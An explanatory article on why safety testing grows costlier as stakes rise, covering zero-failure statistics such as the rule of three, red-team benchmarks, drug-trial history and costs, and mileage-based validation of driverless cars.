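# The Rising Cost of Testing AI Safely as the Stakes Grow

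## What safety testing costs and why the cost rises with the stakes

A safety test is meant to find out how often and how badly an AI system fails, before more people depend on it. Some tests take an afternoon and a few hundred questions, while others take years and need patients, public roads or live computer networks. Much of the difference comes from the stakes, meaning the harm that one failure can do where people use the system.

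A tester can check a language model that drafts emails by giving it a few hundred requests, reading the drafts and counting the bad ones. A bad draft harms nobody during the test, and in ordinary use the sender will usually catch it, so one failure in fifty may be tolerable. If a model sets insulin doses for hospital patients, however, one wrong dose can kill. The tester has to rule out failures far too rare to show up in a few hundred cases and needs a clinician to judge each dose. Eventually the model also has to dose real patients, because written case records can't show how a patient would respond to the doses it chooses.

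Testing takes money and computing power to run the system, and more money to pay the people who judge what it did. It also takes time, during which nobody benefits from a system that may turn out to be fine. If every medical system has to wait for years, testing may limit how fast AI changes medicine. Unlike in the email case, testing a medical system can itself harm people. Testers can often reduce one of these burdens only by increasing another. Running a thousand copies side by side shortens the wait, but if they all have the same fault, they can hurt many people before anyone notices the first case.

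Testers have four main designs for keeping these costs down. Simulation moves the test into an artificial copy of the setting, where failures harm nobody. It can also supply cases that are slow to collect in reality. For this reason, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems statistically, recommends combining labelled test data with simulated tests. Simulations can lack realism, meaning that they may not closely resemble the conditions of actual use. Sandboxing puts the system in an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. This suits agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, because the sandbox can run the real software.

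In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to successively larger groups and decides after each stage whether to continue, change or stop. The first stage may be a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Staging is hard to avoid because, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes, only operation at scale can settle how safe a self-driving car is, and until then the uncertainty is a reason not to operate at scale. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise one way to handle this problem, which is to tie each stage to a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead.

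The fourth design, the regulated trial, exposes real people to the system under conditions that an authority has set or approved beforehand, such as consent, monitoring and rules for stopping. Drug trials are a familiar example. A regulatory sandbox is closer to a regulated trial than to the isolated computer its name suggests, because an authority supervises the development or trial of a product under agreed conditions.

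### The rule of three

How many trials a test needs depends on a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could be before such a result becomes implausible. By convention the line is at 5%:

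(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means only that if the true rate were 3/n or worse, n trials without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time.

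*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or no complications at all. A hundred operations without a complication are still compatible with a true complication rate of almost 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. One widely cited benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails on one in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of passing that benchmark without a failure. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

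The stakes enter through the choice of p. Let H be the harm that one failure does, in dollars, and let B be the expected harm per use that people are willing to tolerate. Each use costs pH on average, so p must be at most B/H. Putting that into the rule of three gives the number of clean trials:

n ≈ 3/p = 3H/B

The number of trials grows in direct proportion to the stakes. With B fixed at $0.10 per use:

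| Harm per failure (H) | Highest tolerable failure rate (B/H) | Clean trials needed (3H/B) | Expected harm in a full run at that rate (3H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 50 | 150 | $15 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $3 million |

The money and time needed for testing rise with the number of trials, shown in the third column. If a clinician needs one minute to judge each output, 30,000 trials take 500 hours and 30 million take 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 working years. A hospital network that sees 1,000 suitable cases a day would finish the smaller test in a month and the larger one in 82 years.

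Higher stakes can also make people want to be surer of the answer, but this adds much less testing than having to rule out rarer failures. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of clean prompts needed by only about half (the 3 becomes 4.6). Kaur works through a version in which the tester starts with even odds that the harm rate is 1% or half that, and weighs the risk of deploying an unsafe model against the risk of an unnecessary delay. If the unsafe deployment is ten times as bad as the delay, the test needs 458 clean prompts, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the test needs 915. Cutting the harm rate in question from 1% to 0.1% raises the 915 to 9,204.

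### Harm during the test

The harm in the last column of the table is hypothetical when the trials run in a simulation, but in a realistic trial somebody suffers it. A system exactly at the limit fails with probability B/H on each of 3H/B trials, so it fails three times on average and causes about 3H of harm. If the testers stop at the first failure, the expected harm falls to about H (strictly 0.95H, since one run in twenty has no failures).

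That harm is only the ten cents per trial that people had agreed to tolerate. But nobody knows during the test whether the system is at the limit, and one that is ten times worse would cause about 30 failures in a full run. Stopping at the first failure keeps the expected harm near H however bad the system is, but only if the testers notice the failure immediately. If an overdose takes a week to show and the system handles 1,000 patients a day, it will handle another 7,000 patients before anyone knows to stop the test.

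Stopping early also leaves the developer without the result it wanted. A test planned to allow one failure needs about 4.7/p trials, compared with 3/p for a test that allows none, and a test that allows two needs about 6.3/p. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the certification of AI control policies, finds that showing a failure rate under 5% at 90% confidence takes at least about 45 episodes without a failure, and that the number needed rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. Even a system whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in a full zero-failure run. A developer that wants to pass therefore needs either a system much safer than the requirement or time to run many more trials.

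### What the count takes for granted

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent actual use, and that the system does not change. Each assumption can fail, and when one does, the system usually looks safer than it is.

Similar trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ when they come in groups of m with correlation ρ inside each group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 clean trials in the example then count as about 8,800, and the bound loosens from one in 10,000 to roughly one in 2,900. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but there is no doubt that correlation lowers the effective number of trials. By the same reasoning, an expert who probes a model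 a hundred times, choosing each probe in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. Agents complicate the count further. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines agents that attempt a dangerous task with several milestones, where the risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Repeated attempts increase the danger differently for an agent that keeps its partial progress than for one that has to start again.

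Running more trials does not help if the trials are unrepresentative. A system that never fails on one mix of cases could still fail at any rate on another, unless something links the two. Kaur found that the prompts in two common safety benchmarks resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the gap is weak evidence of how well the benchmarks match real attacks. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Reality Check* that fixed datasets and tightly constrained tasks are a poor match for settings where people interpret and act on an AI system's output. The obvious remedy is to test in the real setting, but failures there can cause real harm.

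The single figure H also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a hazard, and the consequences differ enormously. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log records only that a failure happened, and not which kind, even deliberately cautious calculations can be dangerously optimistic.

Trials completed without a failure are evidence only for the model version that passed them, because a change made to fix one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They argued that the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Applied strictly, this means that each model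 update resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. A developer can avoid starting over only by giving reasons to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced the extreme form of this problem in civil aviation long before modern AI. The requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure is not absurd, because 1,000 aircraft flying over 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running day and night.

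In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no clever use of test data gets around this. For a slightly stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that a single unit would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

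Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program they examined, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Confirming independence for an extremely reliable system would mean looking for joint failures as rare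 as the failures the original test was meant to rule out. Faster testing helps only with systems that act rarely, and someone still has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli disliked both remaining options, which were to relax the requirement or "give up the notion of experimental quantification".

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They modeled an observer who updates beliefs about a system's failure rate as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the system run for some period without failing, they should give even odds that it will run that long again before failing. Establishing a median of a billion hours to the next failure therefore takes a billion hours without one. (The rule of three requires three times as many because it uses 95% confidence instead of even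 odds.) Littlewood and Strigini also found that debugging has diminishing returns, since frequent faults are found first and the rare ones remain. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Both papers concern what anyone can know about such systems before long use, and neither showed that the systems are unsafe. Their argument has held up well, although cheaper computing has changed where the difficulty lies. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation now allows far longer tests than they had imagined, but this raises doubts about whether the simulated set-up and the mechanism that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what else people know about it, and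 is not a fixed number, as their earlier paper was commonly read to say. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, which highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while also recognising that extreme reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Evidence from before the test

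The natural reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. Engineers know how they designed the system, what they have verified, and how similar systems have behaved, and this knowledge ought to count. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much. Their assessor states only a limited belief, for instance "I am 90% sure that this car meets its design goal", and the method then uses the least favourable assumptions compatible with it. For a clean record, their result comes to

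n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence that the system meets its design goal, ε is the failure rate set as that goal, and p is the less demanding rate that the test has to establish. When ε is much smaller than p, the prior evidence simply replaces the 3 in the rule of three. Even odds (θ = 0.5) give 2.9, almost the same rule. Strong confidence (θ = 0.9) gives 0.75, and weak confidence (θ = 0.1) gives 5.1. For a driverless car designed to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, the clean miles needed to show that it is at least as safe as they are fall from 275 million to 69 million with the strong belief, and rise to 476 million with the weak one.

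A fourfold saving is useful, but the number of trials still grows with H in the same way, and the strong belief has to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a development method's record can contribute. If the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier projects, all similar and all known to have met their own extreme targets, which somebody would have had to establish first. Mathematical proof can also support the belief, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Machine learning makes the belief even harder to justify because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, it rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance from a design.

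Assuming no prior knowledge also influences the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) shows that different ways of expressing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice when no failure has yet occurred. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which considers using knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes to reduce test driving, notes that one popular starting assumption meant to express ignorance puts extra weight on failure rates near zero.

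Even a well-founded prior limits what testing can show. In the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, if the engineers' evidence supports a goal of ε and nothing stricter, no number of clean miles justifies a claim better than ε. Updating the car also reduces the number of test miles the prior saves. If the company replaces the first version after its 69 million clean miles, the new version needs another 19 million, given 99% confidence that it is no worse. With 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the original did, because the strong belief was about the old design.

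The remaining option is to lower H, the harm of the worst failure. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that they don't need extremely reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection the plant needed. A hard dose limit on an insulin pump works the same way. If the limit cuts the harm of the worst failure from $1 million to $10,000, the number of clean trials needed drops from 30 million to 300,000. The limiter can also be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional means.

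## Drug trials: how testing on people became slow and expensive

An insulin pump can have a hard limit on how much it delivers, but nothing similar limits what a drug does once a patient has swallowed it. Companies can only learn what a new compound does to people by giving it to people. Regulators have spent almost ninety years working out how companies may do that, and many of the rules followed a particular disaster or scandal.

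### Disasters and the laws that followed

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug with a good record in tablet form. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the company sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The victims were ill for one to three weeks, and the American Medical Association heard of the first deaths more than a month after the first shipments. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused all the deaths. Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)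 could seize the stock only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies show a drug was safe before selling it. Companies now had to study toxicity in animals and submit a file to the FDA, but the check was weak. Before 1962, according to the FDA, a company could start selling 60 days after filing unless the agency objected, and companies routinely sent new drugs to doctors to try on their patients. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes an unregulated trial of this kind, in which about 20,000 Americans took the sedative thalidomide. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. It never went on general sale in the United States because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data.

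Under the 1962 amendments, silence from the FDA no longer counted as permission. According to the FDA, the amendments also required informed consent from trial subjects, reports of serious side effects after approval, and proof from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The last requirement led to what Global Health NOW calls an explosion in the number of clinical trials.

Proof that a drug works is expensive because it takes a comparison. Suppose 10% of patients die on the existing treatment and a new drug would cut that to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two groups needs about

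n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. That comes to 3,200 per group. If the drug only cuts deaths to 9%, each group needs about 13,500. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the trial, so trials grow as the treatments already on the market get better.

### Consent and ethics review

Other rules were a response to researchers who knowingly harmed their subjects. In 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten conditions for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is voluntary consent. Others require that animal experiments come first, that subjects be free to leave at any time, and that the experimenter stop if injury becomes likely.

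The Nuremberg Code had little force in American law, and many American doctors thought it didn't apply to them. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them what they had. It kept penicillin from them long after the drug had become the standard treatment. After newspapers exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which required ethics review boards at institutions doing federally funded research on people. The act also set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report (1979). Under the report's principles, researchers should respect people's choices, weigh risks against benefits, and share the burdens of research fairly. The last principle directly addresses the abuse at Tuskegee by barring researchers from choosing subjects because they are poor or easy to control.

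Investigators must plan the whole trial in writing in advance, including who may join and what they will tell participants about the risks. A board of at least five people, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, must approve the plan before anyone enrols. A trial at fifty hospitals could once need fifty such approvals, and US rules for federally funded research moved to a single board only in 2020. Requiring consent can also skew the results, because the people who agree to join may differ from the patients who later take the drug.

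### How the phases limit exposure

Testing starts with cells and animals. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) found an average of 31 months between making a compound and giving it to the first person. Researchers use the animal results to set the first human dose, usually at a tenth or less of the human equivalent of a dose that did not harm the animals.

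Phase 1 trials mainly test which doses people can tolerate. A few volunteers take the lowest dose, the staff wait, and the next group gets more only if nothing serious has happened. Many cancer trials use groups of three. If none of the three has a severe reaction, the dose goes up, and if one does, three more people get the same dose. The increases stop if two people at the same dose have severe reactions.

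Waiting between volunteers matters as much as starting with only a few. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 within minutes of one another, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. If the doctors had paused after the first volunteer, only one person would have been harmed. European guidance now recommends this pause.

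Phase 2 gives the drug to patients who have the disease, to look for signs of benefit and narrow down the dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment on a much larger scale. In an interview in *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out that besides giving a yes or no, the trials settle the dose, how often patients take the drug, and which side effects doctors should watch for.

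| Phase | Participants | Length of a trial | Highest rate of serious reactions compatible with seeing none | Share of drugs entering the phase that win approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 100 | several months | 3% (100 people) | 14% |
| 2 | up to a few hundred | several months to 2 years | 1% (300 people) | 35% |
| 3 | several thousand | 1 to 4 years | 0.1% (3,000 people) | 59% |

The fourth column is calculated using the rule of three, on the generous assumption that every participant took the drug. Each phase rules out reactions common enough to harm many people in the next phase. If a drug seriously harms one person in thirty, a phase 1 trial with 100 people will probably reveal the danger after about three injuries. If the first trial had 3,000 people, the drug could injure 100 of them.

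Most failures do come early. DiMasi and colleagues followed 1,442 drugs from large companies, and of those that failed in human testing, 46% did so in phase 1 and 44% in phase 2. Only about one failure in ten came in phase 3 or at the regulator. (Companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons, so not all of these were dangerous or useless.)

Large trials usually have an independent monitoring board, which can see who is getting the drug while the doctors and patients cannot. It can recommend stopping because the drug is causing harm, because the benefit is already clear, or because the trial has no realistic chance of showing a benefit. But checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Five looks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of declaring a useless drug effective to about 14%. One common remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires much stronger evidence early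 on. At the first of five looks, the result must be one that a useless drug would produce by chance less than once in 100,000 trials, and by the last look the threshold relaxes to about 4%. Boards usually accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm.

Even phase 3 trials miss rare reactions. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial will die from it. If a million people then use it, about 100 will die. Monitoring therefore continues after approval, through reports from doctors and companies and sometimes further studies, and regulators can add warnings or withdraw a drug.

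### What a new drug costs

The best-known estimate comes from DiMasi and colleagues, who obtained confidential spending data on 106 drugs from ten multinational companies. A drug that went through all three phases cost an average of $339 million in trials, $255 million of it in phase 3. Most drugs never get that far. Weighting each phase by the chance of reaching it gives an expected $114 million for every drug that enters human testing. Only 11.8% of those win approval, so the successful ones have to carry the rest:

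$114 million / 0.118 ≈ $965 million per approved drug

Laboratory and animal work adds $430 million, bringing the total to $1.4 billion. DiMasi and colleagues then add 10.5% for each year between spending and approval, the return investors could expect from other investments of comparable risk. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This raises the total to $2.6 billion, 45% of which is forgone return.

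Estimates from public records are much lower. Companies listed in the United States report their research spending to the financial regulator, and the filings show what companies spent on 63 of the 355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. After similar adjustments, the mean is $1.3 billion per drug and the median is just under $1 billion, compared with the DiMasi figure of $2.8 billion in the same 2018 dollars. The cost of capital can't explain the gap, because both calculations use a rate of 10.5%.

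Much of the gap between the estimates comes from how they account for failed drugs. The calculation from filings assumes that 13.8% of drugs entering phase 1 and 35% of those entering phase 2 succeed. Using the lower success rates from one earlier study (9.6% and 15%) raises its mean to $2.1 billion, which closes about half the gap. Early laboratory work also contributes, because companies often don't assign it to a particular drug. Adding the share that DiMasi and colleagues had estimated brings the mean to $2.2 billion, even with the original success rates.

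The samples also differ. The filings cover mostly smaller companies, which may run leaner operations, and include more drugs that got accelerated approval. The survey covers large companies developing their own compounds, and outsiders cannot check its data. Industry partly funds the Tufts University centre that ran it. Costs vary enormously around the average in both sources, and those in the filings range from $143 million for one drug to $6.4 billion for another.

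Two newer estimates fall nearer the lower figure. Solomon (2024), in *Mean Cost of Bringing New Drug to U.S. Market Is $879.3 Million*, reports that Sertkaya and colleagues put the mean at $173 million, or $879 million when failures and capital costs are included. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* estimates a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. It also found that each 1% increase in patient-months went with a 0.9% increase in research costs. One would expect this nearly proportional increase if the cost of a trial depends mostly on how many people are in it and how long doctors observe them.

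### Eroom's law

*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. DNA sequencing and chemical screening became vastly cheaper over the same period, which makes the decline harder to explain.

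The 2012 paper proposed four main causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of effective older ones. Regulators tighten the rules after each disaster and seldom loosen them. Companies added staff and money without checking closely what they got in return. And the industry came to rely on screening huge numbers of compounds against single biological targets, which may predict effects in patients worse than the older methods did.

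In the later essay, Scannell gives most weight to the old drugs. They still work and are cheap once their patents expire, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory and animal models poorly predict how patients will respond. More of the failures then happen in people. He also mentions that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s used many patients as experimental material, which may have been very productive but would now cause horror. Part of the lost productivity therefore comes from protecting people.

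The DiMasi figures suggest that trial costs alone cannot be the main explanation for the decline in productivity. Human trials account for $965 million of the $1.4 billion in direct spending, so even free trials would have made a new drug only about three times cheaper, whereas productivity fell a hundredfold. The full effect of testing could be larger, because a demanding trial also rejects drugs whose laboratory work has already been paid for.

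At least recently, rising failure rates have added more to the cost of each approved drug than more expensive trials have. After adjusting for inflation, clinical spending per approved drug was 2.6 times as high in the 2016 study as in the team's previous one. The success rate fell from 21.5% to 11.8% between the two studies, which by itself multiplies the cost by 1.8. Spending on each drug that entered trials was only about 1.4 times as high.

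The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell notes that annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, but each drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies now focus more on rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) finds that efficiency has stabilised, with costs above $3.5 billion per new drug, but that a lasting recovery "remains elusive" because too many drugs still fail late.

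The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the drug industry's return on research rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025, but the 2025 figure would be only 2.9% without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), an executive at a data company says that research spending rose 45% over five years while the number of new drugs entering development fell 32%. A more hopeful sign, from the same interview, is that companies now abandon weak drugs earlier.

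### Cheaper and faster trials

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner than survival. Carpenter describes how the FDA approves some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. This works only if tumour size predicts survival, so Carpenter wants follow-up studies after such approvals.

Adaptive trials need fewer patients because investigators can change them partway through, under rules fixed in advance. Investigators may drop a dose that is doing badly, assign more patients to one that is doing well, or stop early. A platform trial tests several treatments against one shared control group. With 500 patients in each group, testing five treatments takes 5,000 people in separate trials but 3,000 in a platform trial. New treatments can join later under the same approvals and at the same hospitals, although comparing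 them with control patients from a year earlier is risky if care has changed since.

The British RECOVERY trial began testing several possible COVID-19 treatments in March 2020, using very short forms and ordinary hospital staff. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It had also found that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were already prescribing, didn't help.

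The COVID-19 vaccine trials saved time mainly by overlapping steps. BioNTech and Pfizer gave their vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020, began the main trial in July and received US emergency authorisation in December. An average drug in the DiMasi data took eight years from first human test to approval. Trials in those data already overlapped, since the three phases add up to 116 months but only 81 months pass between the first human dose and the application for approval. The vaccine makers went much further, planning the large trial while the small one was running and building up production before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Governments covered much of the possible loss.

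The main trial, with about 43,000 participants, was no smaller than usual. It finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that 170 participants soon fell ill, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Researchers still tested the vaccine on small groups first. Companies and governments saved time by risking more money, while keeping most of the protections for volunteers.

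A fast trial still can't detect very rare harms. Johnson & Johnson tested its Covid-19 vaccine on about 44,000 people, half of whom got a placebo. US authorities paused its use in April 2021 after six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. The speed hasn't lasted either. Deloitte observes that the urgency faded as the emergency passed.

### What carries over to AI

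Staged exposure applies well to AI, since a developer that starts with a few users and waits for delayed effects limits the damage just as a phase 1 trial does. A monitoring board with no stake in the product also applies. AI developers even have an advantage over doctors, because they can rerun the same case on the same model as often as they like, while a doctor can never give one patient both treatments under identical conditions. Hospitals already run randomised trials of medical AI.

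The analogy between drugs and AI models is weaker once the product is on sale. A molecule stays the same, so evidence about it stays useful for decades. A company that makes a generic copy usually has to show only that the body absorbs it like the original, often with a few dozen volunteers. Developers may change an AI model every few months, and each change puts the earlier evidence in doubt, as with the software fixes that worried Littlewood and Strigini. Flu vaccines are a closer parallel than most drugs because manufacturers change the strains regularly. They can do so without repeating the large trials because the production method stays the same and regulators have long experience with it.

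Drug testers can also assume that nobody is trying to make the drug fail. With an AI model, attackers can try thousands of prompts until they find one that produces a harmful answer, then reuse it. A failure that occurred once in a million ordinary requests could then happen every time they use that prompt, and testing with more ordinary users would do little to reveal it.

Consent is also harder to arrange when testing AI. A drug acts mainly on the person who agreed to take it, while an AI system can harm people who never joined the trial, such as pedestrians crossing in front of a driverless car.

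## Driverless cars: road miles, simulation and city-by-city expansion

Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but they already share it with human drivers, whose safety record is well known. Driverless cars are therefore usually expected to be at least as safe as human drivers, which gives testers a target. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, based on 32,719 road deaths that year.

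### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial, so by the rule of three a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. Google, whose project later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles in six years. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would finish the test in six weeks, but this would put 10,000 unproven cars on public roads.

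A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would still cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles and has only a 22% chance of causing none. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving, uses the same zero-failure formula, and that extending a failed test makes it too easy to pass. Suppose the tester responds to one death by continuing to 435 million miles, the distance required for a test that allows one death. A car exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one, instead of 5%.

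Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to prove that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The times in brackets are for the same hundred cars.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
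| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row comes from

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

where H is the human rate and λ is the car's. The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a car that is no better than people at 5%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. Without the second number the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but half of the cars that deserve to pass would fail. Small improvements are very expensive to prove. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, while by the same formula a car that halves the death rate needs about 1.1 billion.

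The human death rate has also changed, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the 275 million miles drop to 224 million, because a higher human death rate is easier to match.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. They recommended simulation, track tests, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

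### Testing before the driver leaves

Developers first test their cars with a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. This protects the public only while the driver is paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber suspended its tests and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

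An attentive safety driver creates a different problem, because the test results then reflect both the human and the software. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but that doesn't show how often the cars would have crashed without supervision. Waymo dealt with this problem by simulating what would have happened without each takeover by a safety driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million supervised miles, and many of the collisions it lists happened only in those simulations. That distance was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the frequency of minor collisions, but severe collisions are much rarer, so detecting differences in their frequency takes many more miles.

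Developers can reuse recordings of real trips to test each new version of the software in a few hours, at little more than the cost of computing. But the other road users in a recording don't react. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind drives straight through it. Developers therefore also build scenarios in which simulated drivers and pedestrians respond to the car, and they vary speeds, distances and weather to produce thousands of versions of one dangerous situation. They stage some of these on closed tracks with real cars and dummies. Tracks are more realistic than simulators, but each run takes a crew and a few minutes, so testers can repeat a scenario dozens of times but not millions.

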